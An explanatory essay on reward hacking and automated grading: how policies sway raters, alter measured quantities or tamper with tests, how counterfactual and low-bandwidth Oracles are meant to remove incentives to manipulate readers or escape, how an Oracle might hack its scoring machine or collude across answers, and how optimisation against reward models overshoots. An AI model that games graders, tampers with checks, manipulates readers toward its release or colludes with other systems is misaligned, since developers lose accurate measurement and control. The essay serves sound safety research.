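# Does replacing human evaluators with automated graders remove manipulation or move it to the grader?

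## What is an automated grader, and what does it mean to manipulate one?

An automated grader is a program that scores the work of an AI system. Developers use the scores to measure how good the system is and to train it, adjusting it so that it scores higher. People did much of this scoring at first, and they still do for some kinds of work. A system trained on people's approval can raise its score by doing better work, but also by manipulating the people, for instance by sounding more certain than it should or telling them what they want to hear. Partly for that reason, and partly to save money, developers now use automated graders for a large share of the scoring.

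The *grader* is whatever assigns the score, whether a person, a learned model or a program. The *policy* is the AI system that produces the work and that training adjusts towards higher scores. Developers want good work but cannot measure its quality directly, so the grader evaluates a *measured quantity*, such as a video clip, the text of an answer or the result of a test run. From this it computes the *proxy*, the score that stands in for the quality people want. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives everyday examples of such stand-ins, including user ratings for helpful conversation and passing tests for working code.

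### One bug, four graders

In an example adapted from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a website lets in anyone who leaves the password field blank, and the instruction is "fix this bug". The policy, a language model that writes code, produces several fixes, and the grader scores each one. The training algorithm then changes the model's internal numbers so that higher-scoring fixes become more probable and lower-scoring ones less probable. Reinforcement learning repeats this process over many thousands of tasks. The changes to the policy depend only on the scores, with no separate check that the bug is fixed.

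A human grader, in this case an engineer, reads two of the fixes side by side and picks the better one. The engineer may run the code or only skim it, and can also read the explanation that comes with each fix.

A *reward model* is a neural network that learns from many such human comparisons to predict which output people would prefer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, sets out the usual recipe. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human comparisons and train the reward model on them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model's ratings. The reward model gives each output a number r, and its training fits these numbers so that the difference between two outputs predicts which one a person would choose:

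P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores mean that people are equally likely to choose either one. If A's score is higher by 1, people choose A about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. For the login bug, a reward model can read the fix and return a score without running any code. According to *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), running tests slows the training of coding agents, and reward models that skip the tests are one way to avoid this delay. Lambert describes the reward signal as "at best a proxy objective".

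An *LLM judge* is a general language model that a developer prompts to score or compare outputs. The prompt often contains a rubric. For the login bug, the criteria might be that the fix refuses a blank password, ordinary logins still work and the code is readable. The judge reads roughly what the engineer would have read. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that the policy then trains towards one model's approximation of human values, including its blind spots.

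A *programmatic grader* is code that scores by running tests, matching an answer, checking a proof or comparing a forecast with the recorded outcome. In Anthropic's version of the login task, tests submit an empty password and a null one, and require the site to refuse both. The *test harness* is the software that runs the work, stores the tests and records the score. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) explains how it builds such graders in bulk. The team takes a repair that programmers have accepted into a public project, separates it from the tests that came with it, and returns the code to its broken state. It keeps the grader only if it fails the broken code and passes the repaired code. This screens out tests that pass everything, but the remaining tests may still not cover everything the bug report asked for.

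All of these graders sometimes pass bad outputs and sometimes fail good ones. The *false-accept rate* is the share of bad outputs that a grader passes; some papers call it the false-positive rate. A false accept in an examination only produces a wrong mark, but in training it also makes the policy more likely to produce the bad output again, so the error reinforces itself. To find out whether quality is rising along with the proxy, developers need a *held-out check*, a second measure of quality that the policy never trains on and the grader never sees. For the login bug, this could be a security engineer's later review of a sample of the fixes.

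### Why people automate the grading

The most obvious reason to replace human evaluators with automated graders is cost. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that one comparison costs about $0.06 from a language model and $0.67 from a human annotator, excluding the cost of training the annotators and setting up the model.

Speed matters as much. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons. A person made the comparisons in less than an hour, while the policy trained on about 70 hours of simulated experience. The accompanying paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017), reports that people gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment. A learned reward model scored the rest.

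Consistency is a stronger argument for code-based graders than for model-based ones. Anthropic lists reproducibility among the strengths of code-based graders, but warns that a model-based grader can vary from run to run and needs calibration against human graders.

Some people hope that a machine grader can't be manipulated. Andrej Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review* describes the rewards behind recent reasoning models, which come from tests and answer checks, as "objective (non-gameable)", and says this lets developers train against them for much longer. Wang and colleagues note that this assumption is common but think it is mistaken, because a checkable signal covers only the final answer and ignores how the model reached it. According to the Qwen Team, tests are cheap and fairly hard to game but measure only a small part of what people want; LLM judges measure more but are easier to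 exploit; and expert reviewers are faithful and robust but too slow for training at scale. This may overrate expert reviewers, since people have been fooled too.

### Three routes to an undeserved score

The best-known case involves a robot hand that researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind were training in simulation to grasp a ball, with human evaluators judging its progress from video clips. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be holding it. The evaluators' comparisons of clips were used to train a reward model, and the hand's policy was trained against that model, so the automated grader passed on an error that began with people. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) lists this among some 60 cases of AI systems that satisfied a goal as stated but not as intended. Later experiments have measured similar errors in people who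 rate language models.

The hand got its score by *swaying the judgment*. The camera worked and the picture was accurate, but the raters drew the wrong conclusion from it. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. For the login bug, the equivalent is a fix that does not work, presented with a confident explanation that it does.

A policy can also raise its score by *changing the measured quantity*, even if the grader measures it correctly. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was meant to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm turned the block upside down. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a recommender system scored on how accurately it predicts what users will click. It can improve its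 score by predicting better or by changing its audience so that they are easier to predict, for example by driving unpredictable users away. A coding policy does something similar if it disables password logins, because the site then refuses blank passwords and passes tests that try only blank passwords.

*Tampering* means raising the score by altering the grader, its inputs or its records. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes interference with the scoring function from interference with the information that reaches it. Its hypothetical examples include an agent that writes its own software update so that its reward function always returns the maximum, and a self-driving car that exploits a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination. In the login bug example, a policy would tamper by editing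 the tests or the recorded result. Krakovna and colleagues explain that tampering always remains possible for a system that acts in the real world, because a goal has to be physically stored somewhere, whether in a computer's memory or in a person's head.

The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. Everitt and colleagues count placing a picture in front of the camera as tampering with the inputs, and placing a hand there is similar. Asking what would have fixed the problem helps tell the categories apart. If the fix was a better view or more careful grading, the policy swayed the grader's judgment. If the fix was a different measure, the grader read everything correctly but rewarded the wrong thing. If the fix was to protect the grader's files or sensors, the policy could reach them.

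*Reward hacking* is the general name for getting a high score, by any of these routes, in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. It is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Overoptimisation* is the same problem as it develops during training, when developers optimise the proxy so far that true quality levels off or falls.

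Wang and colleagues attribute all this to compressing human aims, which have many dimensions, into a single score, so that very different outputs get the same number. Their taxonomy sorts reward hacking by what the policy exploits. The examples in the right-hand column apply it to the login bug.

| Level | What the policy exploits | On the login bug |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | Surface traits that tend to go with high scores, such as length, politeness and formatting | A long, tidy write-up around a poor fix |
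| Representation | Shortcuts that the score cannot tell from real work, such as memorised answers or invented reasoning | Code that handles only the exact inputs in the tests |
| Evaluator | Blind spots of the particular reward model, judge or verifier | Wording fitted to a known bias of the judge |
| Environment | Tests, logs, tools and cameras | An altered test file |

The environment level corresponds to tampering, and the feature level mostly to swayed judgment. The line between the feature and evaluator levels is harder to apply. Wang and colleagues draw it where the policy starts to treat the grader itself as a target, which a single output seldom shows. A long answer may be padded because training happened to reward padding, or because the policy is targeting a judge that favors long answers.

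### Incentive, weakness and disposition

"Manipulate" is an odd word to use for a test suite. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) finds four ingredients in existing accounts of manipulation: an incentive to influence someone, an intent to do so, covertness, and harm. As the paper describes them, covertness and harm concern a human who does not notice the influence and may be worse off for it, so they don't apply to a program, which has no awareness or autonomy. The incentive still applies, and the intent may too, because the paper defines it without assuming a mind, as a process of reasoning or planning about how a behaviour affects an objective. Manipulating an automated grader therefore means raising the score it gives by one of the three routes above, and any harm falls on the people who rely on that score.

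An *incentive* to manipulate exists when manipulation would earn a higher score. A grader has a *weakness* if it fails to catch some bad outputs. A policy has a *disposition* to manipulate if it has learned to look for chances to do so. Each can occur without the others, though people often confuse them. For example, a judge that favors long answers has a weakness, but if its scores are only reported and never used in training, they give the policy no incentive to pad its answers. Carroll and colleagues stress that an incentive does not guarantee that a system will act on it.

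Krueger and colleagues built a toy problem that shows this last gap. In every round, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best honest guess for each is zero. But the researchers added a loophole by which a guess above 0.5 for one number makes the other less variable in the next round, which reduces later errors. Learners under ordinary training did not exploit it. The researchers then kept the scoring rule and the loophole the same but added an outer loop that, at intervals, replaced the worst-performing learners with copies of the best. Under some settings, the learners then began to exploit the loophole.

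Disposition is the hardest of the three to establish. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, sets a demanding test, in which a "reward optimizer" reliably chooses reward without the finished task over the finished task without reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, study *reward-seeking*, which means acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards, even against what users or developers want. They point out that a model can collect high reward without any notion of a grader. The robot hand may well have done so. The grader had a weakness, since a flat picture hides depth, and the hand had an incentive, since hovering scored well. But nothing in the published account suggests that the hand was trying to fool anybody, and Rogero says that early systems in general came upon such behaviour "more or less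 by accident". Reward-seeking is even harder to detect under a sound grader, because a reward-seeking policy then does the same work as an honest one and gets the same score.

Replacing a human evaluator with an automated grader changes the weaknesses a policy can exploit. A confident explanation doesn't change the result of a test suite, so a policy scored only by tests gains nothing from writing one. But training still pushes the policy to raise a score that is only a proxy for something else, and the software that computes the score may run on a computer the policy can access. Is the incentive to manipulate gone, or does it have a new target?

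## If a machine scores predictions that nobody reads, is there anyone left to manipulate?

Automated grading is most likely to remove the incentive to manipulate when the task is forecasting. A program can score a forecast by comparing it with what happened, so nobody has to form an opinion of it. But people read forecasts and act on them, which can change the outcome used for scoring. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads.

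Armstrong and O'Rourke define an *Oracle* as an AI system that can only answer questions. People still read its answers, and a capable Oracle might use them to trick, bribe or blackmail someone into giving it more control. Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately consider a worst case in which the Oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible answers would lead to its release, and release earns the highest possible reward. An Oracle that maximises reward will then give such an answer, whatever the question. Their only favourable assumption is that the Oracle is otherwise perfectly contained, so it can affect the world only through its answers.

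### Erasing the answer

Switching the Oracle off before anyone reads its answer would leave it with nothing to gain from manipulation. It would also leave it with no reason to be right. The *counterfactual Oracle* gets round this with a lottery:

1. A person asks for the value of some quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The Oracle gives its answer, o.
3. A random draw, which the Oracle cannot predict, decides whether an *erasure* happens. The chance is small.
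4. If there is no erasure, the Oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system stores it, waits, takes the true value of F from a source that the designers chose beforehand, and rewards the Oracle according to how close it came.

The Oracle is the policy, the automated system is the grader and F is the measured quantity. People read nearly all the answers but score none of them. An Oracle that persuaded a reader to release it would earn no reward for that episode, so it loses its incentive to escape. Armstrong and O'Rourke write that this works as long as the automated system is not "vulnerable to manipulation".

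*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) translates the design into ordinary machine learning. The system keeps learning while it is in use, but only from a random sample of its questions, and its answers to those questions stay hidden until the correct answers are available. The design doesn't need a reward function. *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) concludes that a simple sequence predictor could be counterfactual in the same way.

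The design makes learning slow. If one question in a hundred ends in an erasure, and the questions are about events three months away, the system gets one training example per hundred questions, and only after a three-month wait.

### Why the honest forecast scores best

The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if the erasure event E happens and 0 if it doesn't, and S is the scoring rule. Write E(F), with brackets, for the expected value of F, the average of its possible values weighted by their probabilities. A *proper scoring rule* is one whose expected value is highest when the answer o equals E(F). A common choice is minus the squared error, −(F − o)². If the answer has no effect on F, the expected score splits into two parts:

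E[−(F − o)²] = −Var(F) − (E(F) − o)²

The variance, Var(F), measures how widely F is spread around its average, and the answer can't change it. The second part is zero when o = E(F) and negative otherwise, so the honest forecast scores highest.

Armstrong and O'Rourke show how to construct many more such rules. For any smooth, strictly convex function g (a curve that bends upwards everywhere), the rule is S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o). The expected score is then the height, at E(F), of the straight line that touches the curve at o. This line lies below the curve everywhere except at o, so the expected score is highest when o = E(F).

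A grader can do its arithmetic perfectly and still use the wrong rule. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and F is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the penalty is the squared difference between F and the Oracle's answer, o, then answering 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.21 and answering 1 gives 0.30. If the penalty is the absolute difference, answering 0.7 gives 0.42 and answering 1 still gives 0.30, so the Oracle does best by claiming to be certain the event will happen.

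The erasure deals with the other way to raise the score, which is to change F. Episodes in which people read the answer contribute zero, so the expected reward is the probability of an erasure times the expected score given an erasure. The answer doesn't affect that probability. The best answer is therefore

o = E(F | E)

the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. And because nobody reads it, F comes out the same whatever the answer was.

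Without the erasure, an Oracle could manipulate both parts of its expected score. It could move the average of F towards its answer, or reduce the variance by making the outcome easier to predict, as the recommender in the previous section does by driving away unpredictable users.

### A company whose profit depends on the forecast

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the idea on 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the forecast, the companies' profits range from 0 to 25. If people do read it, investors and customers react, and each company's profit becomes 0.7 times what it would have been plus 0.6 times the forecast.

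For the company that would make 6, the counterfactual Oracle forecasts 6. People read this, and the profit comes out at 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. If a grader instead scores the Oracle on forecasts that people have read, the Oracle raises its forecast to 7.8, which makes the profit 8.88. It then forecasts 8.88, and the profit is 9.53. The corrections get smaller, and the forecast approaches 10.5, the solution of x = 4.2 + 0.6x, where it produces the profit it predicts.

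| The grader scores | Forecast | Profit if nobody reads it | Profit if people read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only unread forecasts | 6 | 6 | 7.8 |
| Forecasts that people read | 10.5 | 6 | 10.5 |

Judged by its record, the second Oracle looks perfect, but its forecast has raised the company's profit by three quarters. Because each step only corrects the previous error, a learner can arrive at a self-fulfilling forecast without knowing that anyone reads it.

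In the experiment, the Oracle was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, and it learned only from erased episodes. Its error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on forecasts that people read. This is because, under the profit formula, when people read a forecast that would have been perfect unread, the profit is 30% higher than forecast. The experiment confirms that the training rule finds E(F | E). It did not test security, because the network could only output a number for each company and had no access to a scoring machine.

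### Which incentive disappears

A *causal influence diagram* shows what affects what when a system makes decisions. Squares stand for the system's decisions, diamonds for the reward it maximises, and other nodes for facts about the world. Arrows show influence, and dotted arrows into a square show what the system knows when it decides. If a chain of arrows runs from a decision through some fact to the reward, the system may have an incentive to influence that fact.

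In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) draw these maps for a range of safety proposals. In ordinary supervised learning, the system's answer does not affect the correct answer, so no arrow runs from one to the other. That arrow appears if a share-price predictor gets its correct answers from the market after traders have acted on its predictions. The predictor might then predict that a share will be worth nothing in a week. If enough people trust it, the company goes bankrupt and the predictor gets a perfect score.

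The diagram for the counterfactual Oracle contains two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. The answer influences only the first copy, but the reward depends on the answer and the second copy. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the Oracle therefore has no incentive to influence the actual world or to make self-fulfilling prophecies.

Answers can still influence the outcome, as when the forecast of 6 raised the profit to 7.8. The forum discussion *counterfactual control incentives* describes a similar problem with a system that chooses posts by predicting what users would have clicked on if their opinions had never changed. This removes the incentive to change opinions, but in many cases it doesn't fully stop the cycle in which posts change opinions and opinions change clicks. The counterfactual Oracle's training no longer favors answers *because*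 of their effect on readers, but an answer may still do harm by accident.

The conclusion also depends on what the diagram leaves out. In a diagram of a different system, Everitt and colleagues include the physical machinery that computes the reward as something the system can modify, and an incentive to modify it appears. Their diagram of the counterfactual Oracle has no node for this machinery. If one were added, with an arrow from the answer to the scoring machine, there would again be a path from the answer to an undeserved reward. The diagram can therefore show that the Oracle gains nothing by swaying its readers, but not that the scoring machine is safe.

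*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) uses the same kind of diagram to specify how a system should plan. The system works out the best action in a deliberately unreal model of the world, then takes that action in the real one. Holtman builds a counterfactual oracle on this principle, and its safety would depend on the planner actually using the model its designers gave it.

### The scoring machine as the new target

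One objection in a 2019 forum discussion was that the design had only "transferred" the difficulty, because it rules out manipulation by assuming that the machine is immune to it. A sufficiently intelligent Oracle might find it easier to alter the machine, so that the recorded outcome always matches its answer, than to forecast the outcome. People couldn't check for this, because the design forbids them to look.

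Dai argued that the scoring system would be secure because it only computes a simple distance between the Oracle's answer and the correct one. In the comments, Alex Turner called this a large assumption. The scoring system is a physical object in the same world as the Oracle, and making it very hard to hack runs into the same problems as any other attempt to box a dangerous AI, because somebody is still running a system that is "looking for ways to hurt you".

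Dai replied that the machine would only have to hold the Oracle's answer in a memory buffer, with minimal processing, until the correct answer was produced independently, and then compare the two. People could study the question as much as they liked, and even supply the correct answer themselves, provided they hadn't seen the Oracle's. Dai suggested that this would be much less risky than letting people see the Oracle's answer first.

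A machine that scores numerical forecasts can surely be made safe from manipulation by the forecasts themselves. Persuasion has no effect on subtraction, and engineers can test or prove what a small circuit does with every number that fits in its buffer. If the box is perfect, as Armstrong and O'Rourke assume, that number is the Oracle's only means of reaching the machine. Turner's objection is then mostly to the assumption of a perfect box, and I can't see that anyone in the thread answered it on those terms. Real Oracles run on physical computers, and as *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) points out, even the reward for winning a game of Go could in theory be hacked.

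The reply also gets weaker as the questions get richer. A team of experts could write an essay answering a question without seeing the Oracle's essay, but measuring how close the two essays are takes a language model or something like it, so the scoring machine is no longer simple. Somebody also has to choose F and arrange for a trustworthy record of it, which is a separate problem.

Auditors can compare the recorded profit with the company's accounts without breaking the ban on looking at the forecast. They would also have to avoid seeing the score, since a profit of 6 and a score of −4 reveal that the forecast was either 4 or 8. Arguably, they could read the forecast once the machine has recorded the outcome and given the reward, because reading it can no longer change either, although Armstrong and O'Rourke rule this out. But if auditors can cancel a suspicious reward, they become part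 of the grader, and the Oracle again has an incentive to persuade a person.

Paul Christiano, another commenter, thought the discussion should focus on which goal the trained network ends up with, a problem that researchers call *inner alignment*. He thought that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network step by step to reduce its error, won't optimise for hacking the scoring system. Dai illustrated the problem with two imaginary networks. One tries to minimise the real distance between its answer and the correct one, and the other tries to minimise the number that the machine computes. The two behave identically in every episode without hacking, so nobody can tell them apart from their scores.

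Then Dai noticed that the first network isn't safe either. If it escaped the box, it could reduce the real distance by changing the correct answer. A safe Oracle would have to act as if it had no influence on the outcome even when it did, which Dai called "a rather unnatural kind of agent". The post now has a note about this change of mind.

The Oracle must also optimize only for the current question. If it optimizes for later questions too, it can gain by making them easier, even in an episode that gives it no reward. Gradient descent on single episodes does not obviously encourage this, but other training methods do. One commenter pointed to methods that select populations of learners for their performance over many episodes, and the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' toy problem worked similarly.

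Even if the scoring machine can't be hacked, other people's forecasts can still influence the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that after an Oracle's forecast is erased, nobody should put the same question to a second Oracle, because the first could anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. Suppose two firms each run a counterfactual Oracle on the company above, with separate lotteries, and the public reacts to whichever forecast it can see. When one forecast is erased, people can nearly always still read the other. Each Oracle therefore learns to predict 4.2 plus 0.6 times its rival's forecast, and both forecasts settle at almost exactly 10.5. The forecasts are self-fulfilling again, even though neither Oracle has tampered with its grader. To prevent this, the firms would have to share one lottery.

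Dai lists several further problems. In one, an Oracle expects a hostile government or another AI to seize control of its reward signal, so it starts to give answers that suit the future owner. Because of these problems, Dai considers it wrong or misleading to call the two designs in the original paper safe.

### A forecast for a world that the reader has left

Even if the box holds and the scoring machine works, the person who reads the answer has a different problem. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, points out that a forecast made on the assumption that nobody will read it rests on a false premise once somebody does. If the outcome depends on what the reader comes to believe, the forecast describes what would have happened if nobody had read it.

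The counterfactual Oracle forecasts a profit of 6 for the company, but the actual profit is 7.8, an error of 1.8. The error would be zero if readers ignored the forecast, and it grows with their reaction, so this Oracle is least accurate on the questions where a manipulative one could do the most damage. A reader who knows the profit formula can privately correct the forecast to 7.8, but publishing that correction would change the profit to 8.88.

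Heitzig would rather ask for an answer that remains true after people have heard it. The company example has only one such answer, 10.5, but many questions have several. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will see the answer. Announcing 0.1 or 0.9 makes that forecast come true, and so does announcing 0.8, though precariously. A grader that checks accuracy would accept all three, yet the Oracle's choice among them may decide whether the startup survives. Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to use that freedom, for example to favor worlds that are easier to predict.

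Under the proposed remedy, the Oracle no longer chooses its answer, but the answer still influences people. The Oracle reports a set of values determined by a rule fixed in advance. For simple questions about probabilities, and under a mild assumption about how people react, this set is an interval. It runs from the value that would hold if the Oracle gave no information to the self-fulfilling value that a person would reach by asking repeatedly. For the company, the same construction would give the interval from 6 to 10.5.

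An interval is an honest answer, but it is vague and harder to grade than a single number. Heitzig acknowledges that it is difficult to elicit sets with proper scoring rules. An Oracle that reports intervals needs a more elaborate grader than the counterfactual Oracle, which could rely on a machine that compares two numbers.

### Telling the reader less

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the *low-bandwidth Oracle*, people read every answer. To protect these readers, the designers let the Oracle choose only from a list of answers they believe to be harmless. In the extreme case the list contains only "yes" and "no", and it is hard to see how the Oracle could use either word to persuade anyone to release an AI.

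The Oracle might, for instance, predict which company's shares will do best over the next week. With 26 companies on the list, the reward is (26 − r) / 25, where r is the chosen company's actual rank. Naming the best performer earns 1 and naming the worst earns 0.

This design does nothing to prevent self-fulfilling answers, so the questions have to be chosen to avoid them. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the Oracle gives it, and warn against questions where naming a possibility makes it likely. Suppose the Oracle is asked which of their 26 companies will make the largest profit, and being named raises a company's profit by 30%. The leader would otherwise make 25, so any company that would have made 20 or more will come first if the Oracle names it. Six different answers would therefore earn full marks, and the Oracle can choose among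 them on any grounds.

Short answers can also be dangerous in combination, even if each is harmless alone. Suppose the longest message the designers trust is five bits, enough to pick one of 32 messages. If they ask two Oracles for half of a ten-bit answer each, the Oracles could collude to produce halves that are dangerous together. To prevent this, the designers would have to check the first half and reward the first Oracle before running the second. A single Oracle could likewise spread a dangerous message over several harmless answers, so it must care only about its next answer.

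The low-bandwidth Oracle can answer questions that no simple machine could grade. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine asking it which of several research projects will succeed. The users fund the Oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the Oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. Their assessment can be entirely subjective, which makes people the graders again. The Oracle can't write an argument for its choice, but it can still pick a project that will impress the users more than it should.

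## What happens when a system is optimised against a learned reward model?

Most of what people ask of a language model, such as a summary or a piece of advice, has no recorded outcome that a program could check it against. Developers often use a reward model instead. The policy then has no person to persuade during training, but the reward model learned to judge quality from people's choices, and training soon produces outputs unlike any that those people compared.

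### Fitting scores to choices

Each example in the reward model's training data consists of a prompt x, the response that a rater preferred, y⁺, and the response that the rater rejected, y⁻. The reward model gives each response a score, r(x, y), and the formula in the first section, known as the *Bradley–Terry model*, turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Training makes the raters' actual choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of this loss:

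L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the preferred response scores 2 points higher and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Training therefore raises the scores of preferred responses and lowers those of rejected ones, with the largest corrections on pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

This loss does not measure truth or usefulness. If raters tend to choose the more confident of two answers, or the one that agrees with them, the reward model lowers its loss by rewarding confidence or agreement. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters makes it better at this. The robot hand that hovered in front of the ball got its reward in the same way.

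A reward model also makes mistakes of its own where it has no data. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models of each size for each of three tasks. Each set of 25 had the same design and rating data, and differed only in the random seeds for the initial training on general text and the later training on the task. On new comparisons of summaries, the largest models agreed with the raters about 71% of the time, with little variation among the 25. But when two models from different initial training runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. The ratings did not fully determine which features make a response good, and the models learned to reward different ones. Reinforcement learning against one of the models increased the disagreement, because it moved the policy's outputs further from those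 people had rated.

### A machine in the raters' place

Finding out when optimisation starts to do harm requires comparing the proxy with true quality at many points, and human judgments are too expensive to collect on that scale. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced human evaluators with a large reward model. This *gold* model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and its scores were treated as correct by definition. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They kept a tenth of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each of the smaller models and used the gold model as the held-out check.

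They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The *KL divergence* between the new policy π and the original policy π₀ is

KL = the average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over the outputs y of the new policy

If every response the new policy gives is ten times as probable as it was before, the KL divergence is log 10, or about 2.3. Gao and colleagues plotted their results against d = √KL.

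They optimised in two ways. *Best-of-n selection* leaves the policy's network unchanged. The policy writes n responses, the reward model scores them, and only the one with the highest score goes forward. In this case KL = log n − (n − 1)/n. Reinforcement learning instead changes the network, as described in the first section. With the starting policy's gold score set to zero, the gold score R followed a different curve for each method:

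Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α sets how much the policy gains at first, and β sets how quickly that gain shrinks. Both depend on the method and the reward model.

For best-of-n with the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve is d − 0.25d². Its slope, 1 − 0.5d, reaches zero at d = 2.

| Responses to choose from | KL | d | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
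| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 148 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| about 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

With these values, choosing the best of 22,000 responses works no better than choosing the best of six. Choosing the best of 24 million works no better than taking the first response, and choosing from more than that works worse. In the experiments, the proxy score kept rising roughly in proportion to d while the gold score fell, so a developer who watched only the proxy would have seen steady progress.

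Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses. The curve still fitted when they ran the experiment with up to 60,000, which was a fair test because they chose the form before seeing those results.

On the reinforcement learning curve, quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that value. But values of d aren't comparable between reinforcement learning and best-of-n. Reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence for the same improvement, because each step changes the policy that the previous step produced, while best-of-n only searches among the original policy's responses. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of d, the two methods looked much more alike.

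### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. The responses with the highest scores are then partly good and partly lucky. The expected share of a gain in the proxy that is real equals

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in the proxy score is real. The policy's work is then worse than the proxy score suggests, but it still improves with more optimisation. Gao and colleagues think this effect explains part of the gap between the proxy and gold scores, but they attribute the fall in the gold score mostly to outputs outside the reward model's training data. In their example, the longer answer won every training comparison, so the reward model learns that longer is better and has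 no data showing where this stops being true. A policy optimised against it will keep lengthening its answers past that point.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality took longer to fall. More data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Making the policy larger changed little. A 6-billion-parameter policy started better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same.

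The gold model's scores define quality in this experiment, so they can't be wrong. The curves therefore leave out any error that human raters would have made and measure only the error that the learned grader adds. Gao and colleagues also considered their policies too weak to manipulate a reward model actively, and they warn that the curves may not hold for policies that can.

Some evidence from real human ratings comes from a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues, which Lambert describes in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of the textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback. They split a set of human preferences in half and trained a reward model on each half, then trained a policy against one model and checked it with the other. After about 150,000 training samples, improvements on the first model stopped carrying over to the second. This check probably understates the problem,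 since two models trained on the same raters' choices will share any bias the raters have.

Removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimisation either. Some newer methods train the policy directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used another language model to judge quality, and found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods. Correcting for response length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

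### How much more data buys

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If the policy may move a KL divergence of at most K from its starting point, and the reward model has learned from M comparisons, the gain in true quality is at most

σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

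where σ is the standard deviation of quality among responses and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant, and carry no information about the quality of any others. Whatever reward model is trained on the comparisons, the policy can't do better than pick the best of those relevant responses. The best of m random draws from a normal distribution lies at most σ√(2 log m) above the average. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), increasing the data from 600 comparisons to 360,000 raises it by only about 41%.

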